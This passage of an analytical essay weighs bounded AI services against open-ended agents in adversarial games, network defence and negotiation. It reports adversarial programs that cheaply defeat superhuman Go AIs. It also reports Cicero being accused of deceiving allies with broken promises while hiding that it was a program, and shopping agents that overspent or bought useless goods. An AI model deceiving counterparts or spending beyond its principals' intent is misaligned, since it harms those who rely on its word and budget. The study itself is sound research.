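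Each night a separate part of the program tried to compute proper replies to the opening-round bet sizes its opponents had used most that day, giving priority to those furthest from any size in the blueprint. By morning it added the replies that were ready. The professionals' search for weaknesses thus determined which replies the program worked on.

Libratus mostly did not try to learn the professionals' mistakes. Brown and Sandholm explain that a program that adjusts to exploit an opponent can then be exploited itself, just as the guard can when he moves to the second room. The repairs avoid this problem because a better reply to a $150 bet works against anyone who makes that bet.

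This is close to the separation of learning from use that Drexler recommends, and neither process needed a broader goal. But it depended on play stopping overnight. The match averaged 6,000 hands a day, so a weakness that the professionals found in the morning could go unfixed for thousands of hands.

Brown and Sandholm also found that a more predictable strategy can score better on a common kind of test. When they removed actions that the blueprint rarely chose, its result against the previous best poker program improved from a loss of 8 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand to a gain of 18 thousandths, though both figures are within the margin of error. The change also made the strategy more predictable, and so easier for an adaptive opponent to exploit, but the older program did not adapt. They left the change out of the later betting rounds in the full version of Libratus.

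A good player may need only a little randomness. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Obscuro chooses at random among at most three moves, and only when it estimates that doing so is safe. This restriction noticeably improved its play. In 1,000 games against the previous best program, Obscuro won 834, drew 33 and lost 133.

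### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which allows more than 10³³ arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. DeepMind (2022) announced that its program DeepNash had reached the all-time top three on the largest Stratego website, though the best human players were still better. DeepMind described the program's play as converging to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, and therefore as very hard to exploit.

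*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that surpassed them. One network arranges the pieces, a second proposes moves, and a third estimates which piece the opponent has in each position. The program uses these estimates to sample likely arrangements and play out each candidate move in them. This search took about 1.26 seconds per move, and training cost a few thousand dollars.

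Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The researchers told him the program would not adapt to him, and spread the games over three weeks so he could prepare between them. They also paid him extra for each win or draw. Another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this arrangement a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

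A longer test came from Generals.io, an online war game in which players move armies every half-second across a map they can only partly see. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered one version of their program on the public ladder and left it unchanged for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever.

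That player had 256 games to find a weakness. If he had found one early that he could reliably exploit, he would have won far more than 26% of them. Together with Niemeijer's defeat, his result is good evidence that a fixed strategy can withstand study by a very skilled person. Neither contest tested a fixed strategy against a program built to search for weaknesses.

### Weak players who beat superhuman programs

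In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

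Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation that went into KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the new adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50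 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy by studying its games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. People have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found these weaknesses before. Human opponents may therefore miss a weakness for years even though an automated search can find it, which is a reason to be cautious about Ataraxos and the Generals.io program.

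KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later version. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version using a deeper search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the extra practice that KataGo's developers had introduced. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was causing the problem. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

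| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring with few stones inside it | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
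| Different type of network | A ring with small groups inside it | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The newly trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Each defence also worked well against the attacks its developers already knew. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think training against enough different attacks might eventually remove the weakness. Finding those attacks takes most of the computation. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

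Keeping a system private would make this kind of attack harder, since the attackers trained against a copy, but it might not be enough. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An intruder could likewise practise on a security product that anyone can buy and then attack a company that uses a similar one.

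### What the minimax guarantee leaves out

Von Neumann's theorem applies to Go and two-player poker, but it establishes only that an unexploitable strategy exists. A program that approximates such a strategy may be close to it in most positions and far from it in a few. In games this large, nobody can compute exactly how exploitable a program is. The best a tester can do is train other programs to exploit it, and if they fail, the reason may be only that the tester stopped too soon.

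The guarantee also fails with more than two players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from both of the others pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, everyone breaks even on average, and nobody can improve by changing strategy alone. But if two of them secretly agree to choose the same side as each other, the third, still choosing at random, will be the odd one out half the time and lose 1 per round on average. No other choice of probabilities would guarantee her a smaller loss. Pluribus's success shows that a program can play well in multiplayer games without the guarantee, at least when its opponents don't collude.

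Shared interests cause a different difficulty. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, so each driver's best strategy depends on the other's habits. In a negotiation, someone whose strategy is only to limit the other side's gains would turn down deals that benefit both. Diplomacy, the board game of alliances that Meta's program Cicero plays, combines this problem with the problem of having several players.

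The calculation also depends on having the right rules and values. If the contents of the museum's second room are really worth 6, leaving it unguarded three-quarters of the time loses 4.5 per attempt. Guarding it two-thirds of the time would limit the loss to 2. No mixture of guarding the first two rooms protects a third room that the guard doesn't know about. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to help with practical problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. A company can simulate its own network, but not a software flaw that only the intruder knows about.

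Finally, an opponent may act outside the game. If the thief can bribe the guard or find out what the random number generator will produce next, a perfect set of probabilities is useless. An accident outside the game can also cause a loss. The Generals.io program won 22 of 23 games against an earlier learning program and lost the other because its connection failed.

### Whether predictability is a fault of bounded systems

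A bounded system's next move doesn't have to be predictable. The museum's policy needs only a random number each night, and a fixed service can draw one as easily as an agent can. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may be more predictable than such a service, because anyone with a copy of the agent can work out what it will do next. When information is hidden or both sides move at once, failing to randomise is a weakness in either kind of system.

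KataGo's losses had another cause: it had learned a way of judging positions that fails on shapes it rarely met in training. Any system that learns from limited experience can have such a gap. Randomising would not have helped if none of the moves it chose among dealt with the danger to the ring. More planning helped only partly, even in the games with 10 million positions per move. A long-term goal would not have helped, because the longer plan would have relied on the same mistaken judgement. Testing by dedicated attackers before deployment would help both services and agents.

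A fixed system has the disadvantage that an opponent can keep using any trick that works, such as the one attack variant in 100 that the filter failed to block. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning how to beat them. Such defences would need more persistence than Drexler's fixed functions have, but not an open-ended goal.

How much damage this repetition does depends on what the opponent gains each time. A flaw that cost Libratus $5 a hand would have lost it at most about $30,000 before the next night's repair, a small amount compared with its lead of nearly $1.8 million. But if a flaw lets an intruder copy a company's entire customer database, most of the damage happens the first time, and repairing the flaw overnight or using a system that learns from its losses won't get the data back.

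## Opponents who change: retraining, online learning and long-run planning

An overnight repair like Libratus's is useful only if the opponent still uses the same method in the morning. Developers build a service for a specified task, and that task changes when the opponent changes methods. A detector for theft disguised as a backup may work perfectly and still be useless once the intruder hides the files in outgoing video calls. Drexler can reply that development services will upgrade the pipeline too, but the objection is that the upgrades will come too late.

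### How long a defence stays out of date

Suppose the opponent changes method every D days, and the pipeline takes L days to detect the change, build a new detector and put it into use. If L is smaller than D, the pipeline has the wrong detector L/D of the time. With D = 30 and L = 3, that is 10%. With D = 2 and L = 3, the pipeline never catches up, because each detector arrives a day after the opponent drops the method it was built to detect. The old detectors still help if the opponent goes back to old methods.

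The defender does slightly better when changes are irregular. If a change is equally likely at any moment, the pipeline has the right detector e^(−L/D) of the time. That is about 90% when changes come every 30 days on average. It is still 22% when they come every two days on average, because some gaps last longer than three days.

Many attackers keep a method until it stops working. If a method works for L days and the attacker then needs M days to find another, the defence is out of date for L/(L + M) of the time. With L = 3, this is 10% if the attacker needs 27 days and 75% if he needs one. He can also prepare the next method in advance. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools and modify the code until nothing detects it.

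Pooling experience shortens the time needed to notice a new attack. Drexler points out that N copies of a system gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time. If a new attack reaches each company about once in 100 days, a vendor with 100 client companies will see it after about a day. But building and testing a new detector takes as long as before, and pooling doesn't help a company attacked with a method the intruder uses nowhere else.

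### How detectors age

Concept drift occurs when the data a system meets in use move away from the data it learned from. *LAMDA* (2025) measures this for Android malware. Detectors' F1 scores, which combine the share of malware they catch with the share of their alarms that are correct, fall as the gap between training and testing widens, though not steadily. They drop sharply between 2016 and 2017, then partly recover for apps from 2019 to 2022.

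*McNdroid* (2026), which covers 12 years of Android malware, also found that long-term change weakens detectors and causes problems for methods meant to adapt them. Harmless apps change too, so opponents aren't responsible for all of the decline. The two studies are good evidence that detectors get worse if nobody updates them, but they don't measure how quickly a particular attacker responds to a particular defence.

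According to *Trident*, the usual remedy is for experts to label new samples periodically and retrain the detector on them. Labeling accounts for a large part of L. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) explains that the most common way to notice drift is to watch the error rate, which requires knowing immediately which files were malware, and that this information usually arrives late. A company can instead watch for changes in the data or retrain on a fixed schedule. If it retrains every Sunday, the average delay between the appearance of a new method and the next retraining is three and a half days, even if the retraining takes only an hour.

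### A learner that only keeps scores

A system can also adapt without a new version. In online learning, a program chooses repeatedly and is told after each choice how large a loss it incurred. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) gives spam filtering as an example, since spammers write their messages to get past the filter. The opponent may set the losses as maliciously as he likes, within fixed bounds.

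The usual measure of success is regret, the program's total cost minus the total cost of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If f_t(x) is the cost of choice x in round t, and the program chose x_t, its regret after T rounds is

Σ f_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ f_t(x).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Multiplicative weights is a simple method that achieves this:

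1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Find out how every option would have done, and multiply the weight of each one that failed by 1 − ε, where ε is a number such as 0.1 or 0.5.
4. Repeat with the new weights.

Suppose the company has three ways to check each night's traffic, by address, by volume or by hour, and uses ε = 0.5. On the first two nights, only the address check would have caught the intruder. He then finds a way to disguise the address, and on the next two nights the address check is the only one that fails.

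| | Address | Volume | Hour | Chance of using the address check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| After night 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| After night 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 67% |
| After night 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 50% |
| After night 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 33% |

In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale prove that the method works by tracking the total weight of the options. The proof is easiest to follow in a version that chooses the weighted majority's answer instead of picking an option at random. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half the total weight was on options that failed. With ε = 0.5, those options lose half their weight, so the total falls by at least a quarter. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best option, which shrinks only when that option fails. If one of ten options never fails, its weight stays at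 1 and the total starts at 10, so the majority can be wrong at most eight times, however long the contest lasts.

For the random version, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, give the regret over T rounds with k options as √(T ln k / 2), when the loss in each round is at most 1. With ten options, that is about 34 over 1,000 rounds and 339 over 100,000, so the average regret per round falls from 3.4% of the maximum loss to 0.34%. Arora, Hazan and Kale note that their guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the current weights.

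This program acts without approval and carries information from one round to the next, but it makes no plans and has no goal beyond the next choice. It learns while in use, which worried Shah about some services, but it changes only a list of ten numbers that the staff can read and limit. Adapting to an opponent therefore doesn't in itself require an agent.

The guarantee only compares the program with the options on its list. If all ten responses fail every night, the program has zero regret even though the company loses every time. The method also needs to know how every option would have done, but a company often sees only the result of the response it used. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a regret bound of √(7Tk ln k), for T rounds and k options, for a common algorithm that learns from only that result. With ten options, the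 bound is about 400 over 1,000 rounds, or 40% of the maximum loss, and it takes 100,000 rounds to fall to 4%. A trading firm gets that many rounds, but a company defending its network against one intruder probably won't.

### When the best choice keeps moving

Multiplicative weights can be slow to adapt after one option has worked for a long time. If the address check works for 20 nights while the other two checks fail, their weights fall to about a millionth of its weight. When the intruder learns to disguise the address, the other checks need another 20 nights to catch up. If no weight could fall below 1% of the leader's, they would overtake it in seven nights. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (2015) uses a variant of this kind, which adds a small amount to every weight in each round. This limits regret over any stretch of bounded length, not just over the whole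 contest.

Even a program that adapts to change has more regret when changes are more frequent, because it spends more of its time finding out what works. Suppose the best of ten options changes from time to time, and the program somehow knows when to start again with equal weights. Over 1,000 rounds with no change, its regret is about 34. If the best option changes every 100 rounds, the regret is about 11 for each 100 rounds and 107 in total. If it changes every ten rounds, the total is 339, a third of the maximum loss.

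Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, study a more general version, in which costs may drift as well as jump. They limit the total change with a "variation budget" and work out when a learner can still match the best possible average in the long run. They call the extra difficulty the "price of non-stationarity". In the restart example, the average regret shrinks to zero only if the stretches keep getting longer. If the opponent keeps changing every ten rounds, the program can't reduce its average regret by playing longer.

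### Opponents who react

Ordinary regret has a deeper fault when the opponent responds to what the program does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the first player's payoffs are:

| First player's choice | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Now suppose a program that always defects plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. The program scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. To calculate its ordinary regret, we hold the opponent's moves fixed at one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Always cooperating would have scored only 3 against those moves, so the program's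 regret is zero. But if the program had actually cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have too, and the program would have scored 300.

The measure even ranks the worse program higher. The program that always cooperates earns 300. Always defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so its regret is 200. But no program could have earned 500, because tit-for-tat would have retaliated after the first round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe the baseline as one where the opponent reacts to the player's original moves while the player secretly makes different ones.

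Policy regret instead compares what the program earned with what it would have earned from another strategy, taking into account how the opponent would have reacted. By this measure, always defecting has a regret of 196 and always cooperating has none. In this formal setting, a program earns more by considering its opponent's reactions. The pricing programs in Calvano's simulations gained in the same way, by giving up an immediate sale to avoid a later price war.

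A simple learner can get much of this benefit without planning. In Arora, Dekel and Tewari's method, the learner repeats each choice for a whole block of rounds and learns only from the block's average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, a ten-round block of cooperation earns at least 27 points in total, even just after a defection, while a block of defection earns at most 14, so the learner can learn that cooperation is better without a model of why. The method works if the opponent reacts only to a limited number of recent moves and each block is longer than that number. Policy regret then grows in proportion to T^(2/3). This is faster than the square root of T, so learning is slower, but the average regret per round still falls towards zero.

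Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no method works against every opponent with an unlimited memory. Their example is an opponent who punishes one particular first move forever, like a supplier who never again deals with a firm that once paid late. The program can't know which move to avoid until it has made it. The proof applies to any player, including an agent with an open-ended goal. Such an agent might guess better which suppliers bear grudges, but so might a service with the same knowledge.

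### How far ahead a planner has to look

A planner trained to maximise its score over episodes of n rounds against tit-for-tat does best by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, since the opponent can't retaliate until the next episode. Every episode after the first therefore begins with the opponent defecting, and the planner earns 0 in the opening round, 3 in each middle round and 5 in the last. For any n of at least two, this averages 3 − 1/n a round, which is 2.5 with two-round episodes, 2.9 with ten and 2.99 with 100. Lengthening episodes from one round to ten thus achieves nearly all the gain available from a longer horizon, and an unlimited horizon would add only 0.1 a round.

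A fixed end causes more trouble when both sides plan. If both know that round 100 is the last, both will defect in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. This is a real argument against giving a system a stopping point that its opponents know. But people can make the end uncertain and still control it. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating is the best strategy if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. At two-thirds, play lasts only three rounds on average, counting the current one. A company could give a contract a two-thirds chance of renewal each time and still keep the right to cancel it whenever it wants.

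To plan for its opponents' reactions, a system must therefore persist across rounds and have an objective that counts later ones. It doesn't need unlimited means or a goal outside the contest. An earlier wording of LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* counted reinforcement-learning agents trained in episodes as services, and the ten-round planner meets that standard. Longer episodes carry the risk described earlier for Ngo's overseer, because they give a system more time to profit from extra permissions. The company must accept more of this risk when its opponents react slowly, since ten rounds may take a second in trading but take ten years in annual contract talks.

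### Language models that write competing programs

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model adapt to opponents by writing new programs to beat them. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified warriors. A search procedure tested each one and kept the best of each behavioural type, to avoid settling on one style too early.

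The first experiment used a separate 1,000-step search to evolve warriors against each of 294 warriors written by people. A warrior that the model wrote without search beat only 1.7% of the human warriors on average. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average. A defender with the whole collection would therefore do very well if it knew which opponent it was facing, but badly if it had to guess.

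The second experiment ran for many rounds, and in each one the model evolved a new warrior to beat the earlier winners, which stayed unchanged. Across 96 such runs, the new warriors became better on average against human-written warriors they had not trained against, and one of the best beat or tied about 85% of them. Training against all the earlier winners instead of only the latest one produced 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles waste a defender's effort, because the defender keeps rebuilding defenses against old attacks while losing defenses against others.

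Kumar and colleagues' system resembles the development pipeline that Drexler describes. Each finished warrior is a fixed program with one bounded task, and the learning happens between battles. The experiment suggests that a defender can also cope with a short D by building a defence that already works against methods nobody has used yet. However, the human warriors never changed in response, and the search could run as many simulated battles as its computing power allowed. A company gets few chances to rehearse against a real intruder. Kumar and colleagues also didn't compare their warriors with an agent that could rewrite itself during a battle.

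In Foundation Model Self-Play, a related 2025 project by Aaron Dharna and colleagues, language models wrote strategies for games such as pursuit and evasion. In another 2025 project, Yoram Bachrach and colleagues used language models to produce checkers players that improve by playing one another. In both projects and the one described above, the task stayed the same while the opponents changed.

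### When the task itself is wrong

Suppose the intruder stops copying files and instead changes the bank details on the company's invoices, so that customers pay him. The pipeline measures losses in gigabytes stolen, so its recorded losses drop to zero. Multiplicative weights would count every response as a success. Retraining would improve a detector for a theft that no longer happens, and a program that checks network traffic for drift might find nothing unusual. The methods described so far can't correct this mistake, because they all rely on the same faulty measure.

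The first person to notice may be a customer who gets a reminder for a bill she has paid, or an accountant who finds that the payments don't add up. Drexler gives people this job when he distinguishes taking part in development from guiding and monitoring it. People set the objectives and judge the results from outside the process, and he argues that this needn't slow development. But his argument is about basic AI research, and he says that applications acting in the world raise different concerns and often need extensive human involvement. Network defence is such an application, so his argument doesn't show that people can oversee it without causing delays.

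An agent told to protect the company from harm might discover the fraud sooner, since it could decide on its own to examine the invoices. It would need access to the accounts, though, and the company could give the same access to a service that searches broadly for unexplained losses every night, within a fixed budget, and stops each morning. The agent's instructions may also be wrong. If its goal is to keep intruders out, it has no reason to look for an employee who alters the invoices. Somebody also still has to decide what counts as harm, for example whether delaying every payment by a day is worse than an occasional fraud.

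In the lag model, L includes the time needed to discover such a mistake, which can be much longer than the time needed to rebuild a detector. If accountants check the payments every three months, a new fraud goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. If building a defence takes another three days, an opponent who finds a new kind of target once a year leaves the company unprotected about 13% of the time. Cutting those three days to one would barely change that figure, while monthly checks would reduce it to 5%.

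## Negotiation under fixed mandates and with open-ended authority

A company that negotiates through a bounded service has to decide beforehand what the service may agree to. If the other side proposes something nobody planned for, the service can't accept it, however good it is, while an agent with open-ended authority could. But limits can also help a negotiator. For example, a buyer may get a lower price if the seller can see that he cannot pay more than $100.

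### Why a limit can help

A party's reservation price is the worst price it would accept rather than walk away. If a buyer would pay up to 100 for a machine part and the seller would take 80 or more, the bargaining range runs from 80 to 100. Any price in that range leaves both better off than no deal, so each would rather give way than lose the sale, and knows the other would too. A mandate limits what a delegate may agree to, and it can be stricter than the owner's reservation price. The buyer might value the part at 100 but authorise its delegate to pay only 85.

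In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained how a stricter limit can win a better price. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, whose agent may pay at most $16,000. The board that set this limit can't meet again for months. If the seller knows all this, haggling is pointless, and he has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

The limit works only if the seller knows about it and believes it. Otherwise the buyer gives up flexibility and gains nothing. The seller might also commit first, at $19,000, and if both sides commit without knowing about the other's commitment, there is no sale. Or the seller could bypass the agent and bargain with whoever can change the limit.

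That last problem could be serious for software agents, since a company can change an agent's limit in a settings page faster than a board can meet. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) mentions a Google payment protocol in which agents carry cryptographically signed "mandates". A signed limit might serve the same purpose as Schelling's absent board if the seller could read it and the company couldn't replace it before the offer expired.

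An example shows what firmness is worth. A buyer values a part at 100 and doesn't know the seller's cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 70 to 110. She makes one final offer, p. The seller accepts if p covers his cost, which happens with probability (p − 70)/40, so her expected gain is (100 − p)(p − 70)/40.

| Final offer | Gain if the seller accepts | Chance that he accepts | Expected gain |
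|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 62.5% | 3.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 85 | 15 | 37.5% | 5.6 |
| 80 | 20 | 25% | 5.0 |

The best offer is 85. A deal could benefit both sides whenever the seller's cost is below 100, which happens in 75% of cases, but at this offer half of those deals fail.

When a seller whose cost is 92 refuses 85, a buyer without a mandate will be tempted to offer 95, since a gain of 5 is better than none. If sellers expect this, even one whose cost is 75 will refuse 85 and wait for the higher offer. The buyer's expected gain then falls from about 5.6 to 3.1, so a mandate that nobody can raise in time is worth about 2.5 per negotiation to her.

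An owner can also gain by giving a delegate a different objective from her own. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two owners who want only profit but may each pay a manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers then choose how much to produce. A manager whose pay depends partly on sales produces more, and a rival who knows about the contract produces less to avoid driving the price down further.

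Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns 400. If the first owner has its manager put 37.5% weight on sales and the rest on profit, while the second manager still maximises profit, the first firm earns 450 and the second 225. But the second owner has the same incentive. When both owners choose their best weight on sales, 30%, each firm earns only 288.

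The result reverses when firms sell different products and compete by setting prices. Each owner then discourages her manager from pursuing sales, the rival raises its price in response, and both firms earn more, as simulated firms using pricing programs did in Calvano's work. Fershtman and Judd also find that when firms compete on quantity, the advantage of distorting a manager's objective disappears as the number of firms grows.

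In these markets, someone who wants only money can earn more by using a delegate that pursues something else. This counts against sending a money-maximiser to compete, at least where rivals can observe its objective. A capable agent with an open-ended goal might bind itself to a different objective, but it would then also be competing under a limit.

### An issue the mandate left out

Suppose the mandate allows 85 for delivery within a week, and the seller refuses because overtime would bring his cost to 92. Delivering in four weeks would cost him only 80, and the delay would cost the buyer 4, so the possible joint gain would double from 8 to 16. A negotiator with authority to discuss delivery could agree on 88 for the later date, leaving each side 8 better off, while the service with the fixed mandate would reach no deal.

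The owner could instead write the mandate in terms of gain. Paying 85 for quick delivery leaves her 15 better off, so she could authorise any package that does at least as well. The delegate could then offer 81 for delivery in four weeks, which leaves her 15 better off and the seller 1. This mandate is as firm as the original, and the delegate needs only a price for delay, which another service could calculate from the production schedule. The mandate fails if the seller offers something nobody can price quickly, such as exclusive rights to a new design. The delegate would then have to ask a person and risk losing the deal while it waits.

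A new issue can also leave a negotiator worse off. Schelling imagines two projects that each cost 3 and are worth 2 to A and 4 to B. If A and B discuss the projects separately, B pays for both, because A would never spend 3 to get 2. A then gains 4 and B gains 2. But if B can link the projects and credibly threaten to abandon both unless A pays for one, A will agree, since spending 3 brings a total benefit of 4. A then gains 1 and B gains 5.

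A would therefore do better to send a delegate who has no authority to discuss the projects together. Schelling makes the same point about tariff negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars. They can't respond to a threat about some other product, so the other side has less reason to make one. Broad authority helps when the new issue is more like the delivery date and hurts when it is more like the threat, and the delegate may not be able to tell which it is.

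### Cicero and the use of promises

The board game Diplomacy gives players nearly unlimited freedom to bargain. Seven players compete for territory, negotiate in private messages and then move at the same time, and players don't have to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Meta's program Cicero combined dialogue with planning.

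A planning module used the board and the conversations to predict what each player would do. It then chose a move for Cicero and a move to seek from the other player. Together these formed an "intent", which a language model turned into a message. If Cicero, playing Italy, planned to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, the model might ask Austria to support the move. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message.

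The language model learned from 12.9 million messages that people wrote in about 40,000 games. The planner learned by playing against itself, with a penalty for differing too much from human behaviour. An earlier program that learned only from self-play did badly in games with several people, because it didn't follow the customs that human allies expected.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league without disclosing that it was a program. Its average score was more than twice that of the human players, and it finished in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Cicero resembles a pipeline, with a planner, a writer and filters, and people can read the intent that the planner passes to the writer. It could propose any alliance, but its goal ended with the game.

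Cicero's designers trained it to base its messages on the move it intended to make that turn. They say this made it as honest as possible, at the risk of warning the players it planned to attack. Critics later argued that it still deceived its allies by making promises and breaking them. The design helps explain the disagreement. Cicero kept replanning, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and abandon the plan a few messages later. It also based what it wrote about future turns on a model of how people usually play, not on a plan of its own. An ally who loses territory may not care whether Cicero intended to break its promise, and outside a game a company could be liable for promises its delegate makes this way.

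### Language models as buyers and sellers

Researchers have since tested many language models as bargainers. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced an early open-source framework for such tests, including a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger contest, run by a team led by Jared Curhan at MIT. The team asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents all used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and conducted about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer.

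Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, which had several issues to trade, they also earned more points overall. But in negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents earned less and dominant ones earned more. The pricing example has the same trade-off, since a lower offer gains more from each deal but closes fewer deals.

The agent with the best combined score was instructed to prepare for each negotiation by ranking its goals, estimating the other side's priorities and setting a price at which it would walk away. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it won for itself. So setting a limit in advance didn't stop it from finding good trades on several issues, though the contest didn't test the limit separately from the rest of the preparation.

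*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) tested agents that traded real goods. 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then traded for the employees without asking for approval. In the version whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, two of which gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku. People with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking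 prices those sellers had set. Both models had the same budget and instructions, so the stronger model's advantage is evidence for the value of skill rather than wider authority.

Companies already delegate some of this work. Vaccaro and colleagues report that in 2022 Walmart began using a system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts too numerous for people to handle one by one. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, expects agents to be useful for large numbers of small transactions that wouldn't be worth a person's time. If a retailer has 10,000 small suppliers and each contract takes a buyer five hours, the work would occupy about 25 people for a year. That workload is a strong reason for autonomy, but the retailer can still set a price range and a list of permitted terms for each contract.

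### Which failures a mandate prevents

A budget is the easiest limit to enforce if it is built into the payment system. Bansal and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes kept buying without any apparent criteria. A payment service that rejects any purchase that would exceed the budget would have limited the loss to a known amount, whereas a budget written only in the agent's instructions might fail as Knight Capital's limit did. But a budget doesn't ensure that the money is well spent. One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

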